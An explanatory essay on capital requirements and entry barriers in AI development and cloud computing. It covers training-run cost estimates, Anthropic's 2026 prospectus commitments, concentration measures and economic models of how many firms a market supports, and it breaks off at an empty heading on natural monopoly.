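# Capital requirements in AI and cloud computing and who can build new technology

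## What building AI requires and what counts as an entry barrier

Capital requirements are the sums a firm has to raise and spend before it can sell anything. In artificial intelligence they have grown by orders of magnitude in little more than a decade, largely because developers found that models improve fairly predictably with the amount of computing power, or compute, used to make them. Compute comes from thousands of specialised chips, and few organisations can pay for enough of it to produce a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day.

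Using a model, meanwhile, has become cheap. A two-person company can open an account with a developer, send text to a strong model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and pay a few dollars per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which developers measure and price use. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the five largest US technology firms put $400 billion into capital expenditure in 2025 and that forecasters expect $660 billion for 2026. It also reports that the price of using language models, adjusted for their quality, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Whether newcomers have gained or lost from these trends depends on what they want to build and on what counts as a barrier.

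### From chips to applications

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divides the industry into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Data is mostly an input that model developers collect or buy, so the other four layers are enough to track spending.

At the first stage, a chip designer such as Nvidia spends hundreds of millions of dollars and years of engineering on a design but owns no factory. It buys design software and ready-made circuit blocks from specialist vendors and pays a manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwanese firm TSMC, to produce the chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, whose most advanced machines for printing circuits have no substitute, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Most of the finished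 chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia sells them to data centre operators.

A cloud provider buys those chips, along with buildings, cooling equipment, network links and a lot of electricity, and sells time on them over the internet. The biggest providers are called hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent capacity to the public, while Meta builds on a similar scale mainly for itself. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius rent out compute almost entirely for AI.

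Model developers are the heaviest users of cloud computing. They rent or own compute, gather data and hire scarce researchers to train a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer can keep that file private and charge for answers, by subscription or per token, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run under a licence, which makes it an open-weight model. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it also needs chips, though far fewer for any single request than training does.

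Application builders come last in the chain. They sell products such as coding assistants or tools for searching contracts, and they either pay a developer for access to its model or download an open-weight model and rent chips to run it. Some also fine-tune, which means giving an existing model a little more training on examples from their own trade. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, write that fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and that the business customer usually already has the necessary data.

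Some companies operate at several of these stages, which economists call vertical integration. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed US firms operated in an average of two layers in the early 2000s and, more recently, in three to four. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains its Gemini models on them and builds Gemini into its own products, so a start-up that pays for Gemini may be buying from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest, have much less to sell in chips or cloud services.

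### What renting changes

Most small firms never face the cost of a data centre, because they rent. The classic account of why that matters, *A View of Cloud Computing* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2010), describes a service that needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. An owner must buy for the peak and so pays for 500 × 24 = 12,000 server-hours a day, while a renter pays only for the 7,200 it uses. Renting is therefore cheaper as long as the hourly price stays below about 1.7 times the hourly cost of owning. It also shifts the risk of misjudging demand to the provider. When the video service Animoto became available through Facebook, it went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, far more than it could sensibly have bought in advance. *Six advantages of cloud computing*, Amazon's sales case for AWS, lists trading fixed expense for variable expense as the first advantage.

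The same arithmetic favours owners when the load is steady. A training run keeps its chips busy continuously for weeks, so peak and average use coincide and the factor of 1.7 falls to 1. The renter then saves nothing on idle machines and still pays the provider's margin. Very large renters also give up much of their freedom to leave. The OECD's infrastructure paper cites a $300 billion contract under which Oracle is to supply OpenAI with computing power. A commitment of that size has most of the features of a capital investment, however it is accounted for.

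Three further terms apply whether a firm owns or rents. A fixed cost stays the same however much the firm sells. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A sunk cost does not vary with output either, but the firm cannot get it back if it leaves the market, which is how Carlton (2005), in *Barriers to Entry*, distinguishes it from an ordinary fixed cost.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and then $1 on inference for every million tokens it sells. If it sells 100 million units of a million tokens, its average cost is $11 per unit. At a billion units the average falls to $2, and at ten billion to $1.10. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the customers cannot match the leader's price without losing money. Vipra and Korinek based much of their case on these economies of scale, and concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards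 a natural monopoly, in which one producer could serve everyone at the lowest cost.

A developer that trains on rented chips may report no capital expenditure, but the billion is just as fixed a cost. It is also more completely sunk, because an owner could at least resell the hardware. Cloud rental spares a newcomer from buying a data centre, but not from paying for the training run. An application builder is in a far easier position because its payments to its model supplier rise and fall with its sales.

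### When a large bill is a barrier

Economists have argued for seventy years about whether a large capital requirement, such as a billion-dollar bill, is a barrier to entry. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces the disagreement to two definitions.

In 1956, Joe Bain defined an entry barrier as an advantage that established sellers have over potential entrants, measured by how far the sellers can "persistently raise their prices above competitive levels" without drawing in new firms. He found that industries with large capital requirements also tended to have high profits, and he counted such requirements as barriers. On this view, the need to raise the billion is a barrier if five companies can raise it and they charge well above cost year after year without a sixth entering.

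George Stigler defined an entry barrier in 1968 as a cost that newcomers must bear and established firms do not. Established AI firms paid for their training runs too. If a newcomer can buy the same chips at the same price, hire equally good people and raise money on the same terms, it faces no barrier in Stigler's sense, however large the sum.

Those conditions often fail, so under Stigler's definition the answer is "not always" rather than "no". Suppose the incumbent borrows its $1 billion at 5 per cent a year and the newcomer, with no track record, borrows at 15 per cent. After two years the incumbent owes about $1.10 billion and the newcomer about $1.32 billion. The $220 million difference is the barrier in Stigler's sense. The gap would widen if the newcomer also paid more for chips or lacked user data. It can also close or reverse, because a newcomer that copies published methods and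 buys better chips a year later may spend less than the incumbent did.

The choice of definition has decided lawsuits. McAfee and Mialon cite a 1984 case against the telephone company AT&T in which a US appeals court reasoned as Bain did and treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier. In the same year, another appeals court followed Stigler and found no entry barriers in the rubbish-collection business.

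Carlton criticizes both definitions. He repeats an example of Stigler's own, in which a government issues exactly 100 licences to operate in an industry and lets firms trade them freely. Every firm pays the market price for a licence and earns a normal return, so by Stigler's test there is no barrier, although nobody can open a 101st firm. Carlton finds this a strange use of the word. He also argues that Bain never explained how a capital requirement leads to high prices, since prices also depend on how hard the firms already in the market compete. Carlton would rather ask how quickly entry brings down high prices, because customers benefit little if that takes decades.

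McAfee and Mialon take a similar view, distinguishing "economic" barriers, which fit Stigler's definition, from "antitrust" barriers, which are any costs that delay entry and thereby leave society worse off. Sunk costs are usually only antitrust barriers, and they delay entry when the market is uncertain. A firm that cannot recover its money has reason to wait until it knows more about the market, and while it waits the incumbents face no new competition. McAfee and Mialon also note that most firms can pay large capital costs if entry is profitable, so whether these costs prevent entry depends largely on whether investors will back an unproven entrant.

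Time seems the better test for AI, where a new model can overtake the best one within months but a data centre takes much longer to build. A working definition has to cover both time and Stigler's cost gap, so an entry barrier here means anything that keeps a capable newcomer out of a market or puts it at a lasting cost disadvantage.

### Concentration, competition and opportunity

Regulators often begin with something easier to measure. Market concentration describes how far a few firms account for most of the sales, and there are two standard gauges of it. The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few firms, commonly four. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, squares every firm's percentage share and adds the squares, so that large firms weigh more heavily. It runs from near zero, for a market of countless tiny sellers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Here are both for an invented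 market with six sellers of rented chips:

| Firm | Share of sales (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 25 | 625 |
| C | 15 | 225 |
| D | 10 | 100 |
| E | 5 | 25 |
| F | 5 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **2,600** |

The four-firm ratio is 40 + 25 + 15 + 10 = 90 per cent, and the HHI is 2,600. If the top four instead held 22.5 per cent each, the ratio would still be 90 per cent, but the HHI would drop to 2,075 because no firm would be larger than the other three. The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission class a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the FTC kept them in force under chairman Andrew Ferguson.

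Market shares at a single moment can mislead, though. If firm A collapsed next year and a start-up took over its 40 per cent share, the HHI would still be 2,600 despite the new leader. This is why the OECD's policy brief treats concentration at one moment as less important than contestability, meaning whether outsiders can still challenge the leading firms.

Hard competition can even cause concentration, a point Carlton takes from the economist John Sutton. Suppose every firm in a market has fixed costs of $1 billion a year. If the firms avoid undercutting one another and together earn $10 billion a year above their marginal costs, ten equal firms can survive, with an HHI of 1,000. If they compete on price until that total falls to $3 billion, only three can cover their fixed costs, and the HHI rises to 3,333 even though customers pay less.

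Opportunity, the chance for a capable outsider to start something and make a living from it, is a third thing. Stigler's 100 licensees, if equal in size, have an HHI of just 100, yet an outsider can enter only by buying one of them out. A price war among three giants closes their own market to a fourth firm but gives cheap supplies to the thousands of firms that buy from them. AI somewhat resembles the second case, so a single verdict on "the AI market" is of little use to someone deciding whether to start a company.

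### Three kinds of builder

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it, for reasons that had more to do with inputs than ideas. Many more engineers can build a model somewhat behind the best than can build the best one. Vipra and Korinek thought the price of compute was too low to deter entry for long at that year's level of performance, and that the serious obstacle was building larger and more capable models. If they were right, the barrier moves with the frontier, and a sum that shut out nearly everyone in one year may be within reach of a well-funded start-up some years later.

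Builders therefore fall into three groups. Frontier developers train the strongest models. Followers train models close to the frontier some months later and at lower cost, and many publish the weights. Application builders make products on top of models that others have trained. An independent developer, meaning a person, start-up or university group outside the large platform companies and the best-funded laboratories, could in principle belong to any group but would face different kinds of obstacles in each. Capital is the main obstacle for frontier developers. The risks the OECD lists for applications have little to do with capital and much to do with customers who find it costly to switch and large platforms that bundle AI into products people already use.

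The three groups raise separate questions about who can train the strongest models, who can train models slightly behind them, and who can build products on top of these models.

The evidence comes from very different sources. Company accounts and cost estimates show what the largest firms spend, and economic theory predicts when such spending should deter others. Usage and price records show how the market changes from month to month, and official inquiries use documents that companies would not otherwise release. Earlier technologies provide comparisons. Investment records show who gets funded, trials and firm counts provide evidence on whether AI helps people start companies, and surveys and publication records cover researchers' access to compute. Case studies add detail that averages hide, but they rarely include founders who never raised money.

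## What frontier models and data centres cost, from accounts and filings

Few developers publish what a training run cost them, so most figures are outsiders' estimates based on the number of chips, how long they ran and a guess at the price. Better evidence has been available for a few companies since January 2026, because firms that sell shares to the public have to disclose their spending. Accounts cover all of a company's spending in a quarter or a year, while an estimate usually covers one run, so the two can differ by a factor of ten without either being wrong.

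### The price of one run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips that cost $40,000 each, including a share of the servers and network around them. The chips will last four years. The run keeps them all busy for 100 days, which makes 24 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts with its cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the developer can put several prices on the same run:

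| What it measures | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | 10,000 × $40,000 | $400 million |
| Amortised cost of the chips | $400 million × 100 ÷ 1,460 days | $27 million |
| Energy | 24 million chip-hours × 1.25 kW × $0.10 | $3 million |
| Renting the chips | 24 million chip-hours × $2 | $48 million |

The amortised cost is the share of the chips' price assigned to the 100 days of the run. Adding energy brings the total to about $30 million, a fair measure for a company that has other work for the chips on the remaining 1,360 days. Renting costs more because the cloud provider has to cover its buildings, staff and idle hours, and make a profit.

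An entrant that owns no chips would pay at least $48 million rather than $30 million, and only if a cloud company will rent it 10,000 connected chips for exactly 100 days. A one-year contract at the same hourly price would cost $175 million. If no one will rent to it on acceptable terms, the entrant needs $400 million for chips, before the cost of a building to put them in. Owning chips is also not always cheaper than renting. If they stood idle for half of their four years, the amortised charge for this run would double to about $55 million, more than the $48 million rental.

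Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the compute and cost of AI, and at Stanford University applied both methods to real models in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). They refined the first method by replacing the fixed life with a loss in value of about 28 per cent a year, based on how quickly newer chips outperform older ones. The invented run would then carry a charge of about $35 million if it used new chips and $26 million if the chips were already a year old. The rental method gave results about twice as large on average. Cottier and colleagues expected it to overestimate costs, because large developers mostly own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud provider.

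Buying the hardware to train a model can cost far more than using it for the training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, while the hardware itself cost $800 million to buy. They consider the purchase cost the better guide to capital barriers. That seems right for a company that has to buy its hardware, but a newcomer with a good rental contract would need an amount somewhere between the two.

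### Growth since 2016

Cottier and colleagues traced 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. From 2016 the amortised cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year. The two methods give cost levels that differ by a factor of two but similar growth rates, so the trend is more reliable than the levels. The weakest data concerned Google's own chips, whose production cost the researchers had to estimate. Without the models Google trained on those chips, growth was nearly threefold a year.

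Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra). Staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, computing hardware 47 to 64 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figures are uncertain because they inferred workloads from lists of contributors, typically assuming that each person spent a fifth of their time on the model. They also assumed, based on the few projects that had published details, that development used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final training run.

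A projection of the trend from GPT-4 put the most expensive publicly announced training run at about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Later evidence suggests that much of the growth went into experiments and serving customers instead.

### Research costs more than the final run

Before the final training run for a model, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains other models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) measured the final run's share of the research budget, using the compute costs that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

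They took each company's spending on research compute from its listing documents, then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models it released one quarter later. For each model, they divided the number of arithmetic operations in training by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate.

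| | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

All three shares imply more research around the final run than Cottier and colleagues assumed, although the comparison is inexact because a company's yearly budget also pays for ideas that will go into later models. At MiniMax's share, the invented run's $48 million of rent implies an annual research bill of about $210 million, and at OpenAI's, $500 million. The cost of a final run, such as the under $6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave for its V3 model, is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer must raise.

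If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer from the leaders should be able to avoid much of that spending. It can read published papers or train on text generated by a frontier model (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Even MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12 per cent without its video model Hailuo, whose training cost Denain and Wu could estimate only as between $5 million and $51 million.

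The ratios are therefore weak evidence of how much followers save, and the totals are more informative. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much on research compute as OpenAI and still released models that attracted paying customers. Spending in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year is far beyond the means of a university group or a small start-up, but venture and stock-market investors have been willing to fund it.

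They have to keep paying, because followers lose money. Epoch AI has split the spending of three developers by purpose, using listing documents for the Chinese companies and press reports for Anthropic:

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
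| Staff and other | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| **Total spending** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

Anthropic spent a little over two dollars for every dollar of revenue, MiniMax nearly six and Z.ai almost twelve. Z.ai's research compute alone cost almost seven times its revenue. Companies that follow the frontier developers spend less in total, but they have much less revenue to cover it.

### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

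The fullest public accounts of a frontier developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and from the amendments of November. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gives its compute expense for the first half of the year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue and operating results, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, the compute expense for the third quarter. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year gives the first:

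| $ billion, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 3.3 | 70 cents | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48 cents | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58 cents | −0.6 |

Compute cost the company 160 per cent of its revenue in 2025. That share has since fallen, as one would expect from economies of scale.

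The setback in the third quarter came from the cost of short-term compute. About half of that quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, went to capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations also weighed on the result. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

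For a company that plans to rent the computing power for a frontier model, the premium on short-term capacity matters more than the quarterly loss. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and still paid extra for chips at short notice. A newcomer with weaker credit is unlikely to get better terms, and it can get the lower price only by committing to pay for years of capacity before it knows what its model will earn.

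### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Estimates of Anthropic's promised spending on compute differ because the October prospectus left the total blank and reporters added up different parts of it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in deals with various providers and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity between 2028 and 2031. Others, including *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), put it at roughly $800 billion.

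Two groups of contracts seem to explain most of the difference. One is a series of deals with the rocket company SpaceX, which also owns large numbers of Nvidia chips, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The other is $125.2 billion in rent over five years for Anthropic Direct, an arrangement in which Anthropic leases chips itself and partners run dedicated data centres for it. Adding both to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion.

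Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including SpaceX, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Adding the $125.2 billion in rent and the upper estimate of $150 billion for 2028 to 2031 to the lower figure gives almost exactly $750 billion. This is arithmetic on reported figures, and Global Data Center Hub warned that measures in the prospectus overlap and cannot safely be added.

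Anthropic's amendment of 2 November disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, replacing earlier guesses. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), that total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, which would take it past $1 trillion. The next amendment, of 10 November, raised the main figure to $900.9 billion.

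EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Part of the total may never come due. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise its own financing, or can be terminated. Either side can also end the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in early 2027.

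*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has firm commitments to pay at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed.

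Almost none of this shows up as capital expenditure. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, which understates the capital needs of frontier AI by orders of magnitude.

### Who pays for the data centres

Under the assumptions of the invented training run, a data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, holds 800,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips cost $32 billion, or $8 billion a year over four years, excluding land, buildings and a grid connection. Electricity adds about $0.9 billion a year. Real sites will differ with the price and power draw of their chips, but hardware should be the largest cost under any plausible assumptions. The invented run needs only 12.5 megawatts, an eightieth of the site's power. Gigawatt campuses matter to companies that serve many millions of users and run thousands of experiments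 at once, but a follower can do without one.

The hyperscalers pay for most of this construction. According to the OECD figures cited earlier, forecasters expected the five largest US technology firms to spend $660 billion in 2026. That would buy the chips for about twenty gigawatts and leave nothing for buildings. For years these firms could rely on their large profits from advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services, but in 2026 they have also borrowed heavily. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Even if all of that went into data centres, more than half of the $660 billion would have to come from elsewhere, chiefly operating cash.

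Frontier laboratories without such a business rely on other companies to finance their infrastructure. By the end of June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. Global Data Center Hub compares the arrangement to a shop chain signing a long lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can borrow against the lease. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five, so its landlords and power suppliers depend on it being able to pay through several generations of hardware.

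Suppliers also lend. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's shareholders, landlords, customers and rivals. Their prospects depend partly on Anthropic, since Sean calculates that its minimum commitment equals about 19 per cent of the future cloud revenue that Amazon had under contract in September.

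The Bank of England was worried about this sort of loop when it described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026. It argued that stress in one place becomes more likely to spread. It also thought that share prices still looked stretched on some measures and relied on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Smaller cloud firms would probably feel a credit squeeze first. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, though he sells compute and stands to gain from his competitors' troubles. Anthropic added a warning that its suppliers might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all if their financing failed.

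The remaining source of capital is equity. Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all, alongside a private placement (Anthropic 2026). In May it had raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Mowshowitz pointed out that in October the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised, which suggests the money has a purpose beyond paying current bills. A landlord or lender will accept a 20-year commitment from a tenant with $131 billion in the bank, but not from an equally capable laboratory with $500 million.

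This comes close to an entry barrier in Stigler's sense. But Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021, so the disadvantage has not always been permanent. It built its credit while frontier training runs cost tens of millions of dollars. A laboratory starting now would have to build its credit while competing with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

### Cheaper algorithms and uncertain estimates

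Despite this spending, there is evidence that training runs are smaller than people had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

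Denain and Wu's method converts that number into a dollar cost. They assumed that a chip achieves between 15 and 35 per cent of its theoretical speed during ordinary training and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On the chips in their study, an export version of Nvidia's H100, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million, with a middle estimate of about $250 million. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost, while newer chips would lower it. At $250 million, such a run would cost about 2.5 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

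Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of performance takes about a sixth of the compute twelve months later. If the trend held exactly, matching a model that cost $250 million to train would cost about $42 million after one year and $7 million after two, even if chip prices didn't fall. This drop in cost doesn't depend on followers getting better access to capital, and it is the best reason to expect that there will still be many of them.

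The leaders can use the same algorithms, though, and they find many of them first. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the finding that experiments take most of the research budget. If he is right, a newcomer to the frontier must fund a research programme costing billions of dollars a year, and the money for a single training run would cover only the last step. How much a follower can save then depends on how quickly the leaders' methods become known, and companies have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

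Outside estimates of all these quantities can be too high or too low. The range from $120 million to $560 million reflects uncertainty only about chip speed and rental price, and assumes the number of operations is known. Outsiders have to guess that number too, and Kaplan's remark suggests that they have guessed too high. Estimates of company-wide spending have been more accurate. Epoch AI's reconstruction from press reports implied that Anthropic's compute cost 151 per cent of its revenue in 2025, compared with 160 per cent in the prospectus.

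## What economic theory says about high fixed costs and newcomers

High fixed costs keep newcomers out only if customers spend too little to repay them. A research budget of $5 billion a year makes no sense in a market worth $6 billion but is an ordinary expense in one worth $600 billion. Economists' models of how many firms a market can support differ mainly in what the fixed spending buys and how much of it a firm can recover. These models apply most to frontier developers and followers, because application builders pay per token and have few fixed costs to recover.

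### How many firms fit

In the simplest model, firms decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a fixed cost F that it cannot recover. The entrants then compete as the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price settles where customers will buy everything the firms produce. Customers spend a total of S whatever the price.

If there are n identical firms and one of them raises its output by 1 per cent, total output rises by 1/n per cent and the price falls by about the same proportion. The firm's revenue therefore grows by only 1 − 1/n per cent. It stops expanding when the extra revenue equals the extra cost of production. At that point marginal cost is 1 − 1/n of the price, and the remaining 1/n is margin. If total market sales are S, each firm sells S/n and keeps 1/n of that, so it earns S/n² towards its fixed cost, F.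 Firms enter until S/n² falls to F, so n is the square root of S/F.

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year (S) and each firm has a fixed cost of $4 billion a year (F). Five firms would each earn 100/5² = $4 billion before the fixed cost and break even. A sixth would reduce each firm's earnings to about $2.8 billion, so it stays out. If customers' spending and the fixed cost both quadruple, there is still room for five firms. If only the fixed cost quadruples, to $16 billion, there is room for two, because a third would reduce each firm's earnings to about $11 billion.

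The 2.4-fold annual growth in training costs up to 2023 does not by itself show whether the industry is closing to newcomers, because the market is growing too. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revision of a 2023 paper, was published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025. It explains that rising costs quickly reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but better models also enlarge the market. Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. Entry is harder than a simple comparison of the two suggests, because the number of firms a market can support rises only with the square root of market size divided by fixed costs. That ratio must quadruple to make room for twice as many firms.

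The formula depends on Cournot competition, but the general pattern also holds in other models. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, reviewed models in which firms set prices, sell differentiated products or collude. In all of them, the number of firms rises with market size and falls with fixed costs. It also falls as price competition gets harsher, the effect that Carlton took from Sutton.

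Polo also points out that free entry can bring in too many firms. When products are identical, a newcomer takes much of its revenue from existing firms and spends the fixed cost F again to make a product they already sell. When products differ, customers gain from the extra variety, and the market may end up with too few firms.

### When firms choose how much to spend

The fixed cost in that model is a given, like the price of a steel plant. But AI developers choose how much to spend on an AI model, and they spend more when the potential reward is larger. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) developed a theory of this kind of spending, which economists call an endogenous sunk cost. His main example was advertising, and he later extended the theory to research.

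Each firm now enters, chooses a quality u, pays a fixed cost F(u) = u^γ and then competes as before. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how steeply that cost rises with quality. With γ = 3, doubling quality multiplies the fixed cost by eight. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, so a firm that improves its product takes sales from the others.

Once entry has stopped, the N firms in the market break even, so u^γ = S/N². No firm can gain by changing its quality, either. For a firm that moves slightly above its rivals, the Cournot stage works out so that 1 per cent more quality adds 1 per cent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ to its earnings. The same improvement adds γ per cent to its fixed cost. At the best choice of quality the gain and the cost are equal:

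γu^γ = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Putting S/N² in place of u^γ gives γ = 2(N − 1)²/N, or

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The number of firms the market can support, N, does not depend on the market's size. With γ = 3, N is about 3.2, so the market supports three firms whether customers spend $10 billion or $10 trillion. In a market a hundred times larger, each firm spends a hundred times as much and offers quality 4.6 times as high, and a fourth firm still cannot break even.

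Having few firms in a market need not hurt customers. Ford and Stern's *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (2011) gives an example with γ = 2 and a minimum cost of entry. The number of firms rises to about three as the market grows to a size of 1,000. Beyond that size, firms start competing on quality and their number falls towards 2.6. Extending the paper's figures to a market size of 10,000 gives a price about 9 per cent higher than at 1,000 and quality about three times as high.

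AI fits the model's main assumption well, because more compute raises capability fairly predictably and most of the spending comes before the first sale. The value of γ is much less certain. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, note in their essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a hundred times as much, γ is about 6.6 and the market has room for five firms. If it takes a thousand times as much, γ is about 10 and there is room for nearly seven.

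However, quality in Sutton's model means what customers will pay for, which can rise much faster than a test score. Suppose an AI agent has to get a hundred steps right in a row. At 98 per cent reliability per step it succeeds 13 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. If customers value finished tasks, a small technical improvement is worth a lot of money, which lowers the effective γ and the number of firms.

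The number of firms a market can hold also depends on how readily customers switch. Polo uses a simpler model by Richard Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and each firm's market share depends on its advertising raised to some power. If the power is 1.5, a market of any size holds at most three firms, and if it is 2, at most two. If it is 1 or less, there is no limit on the number of firms, because extra spending wins too few customers to justify escalating. People who stay with a familiar chatbot, or use two or three at once, bring AI closer to this last case.

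The ceiling also holds only if quality comes from fixed spending, and some of AI's improvement costs money on every request. Models that reason at length before answering use more inference compute, and the OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. Where a better answer costs more to produce, a cheaper, weaker model can keep the customers who don't need the better answer.

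Sutton's model leaves out copying. If methods available to everyone cut the cost of every level of quality, say, to a sixth, the factor cancels and the number of firms, N, stays the same, because the leaders spend their savings on still better AI models. Followers gain only if they can reach the leaders' earlier quality for less than the leaders paid.

### The case for natural monopoly

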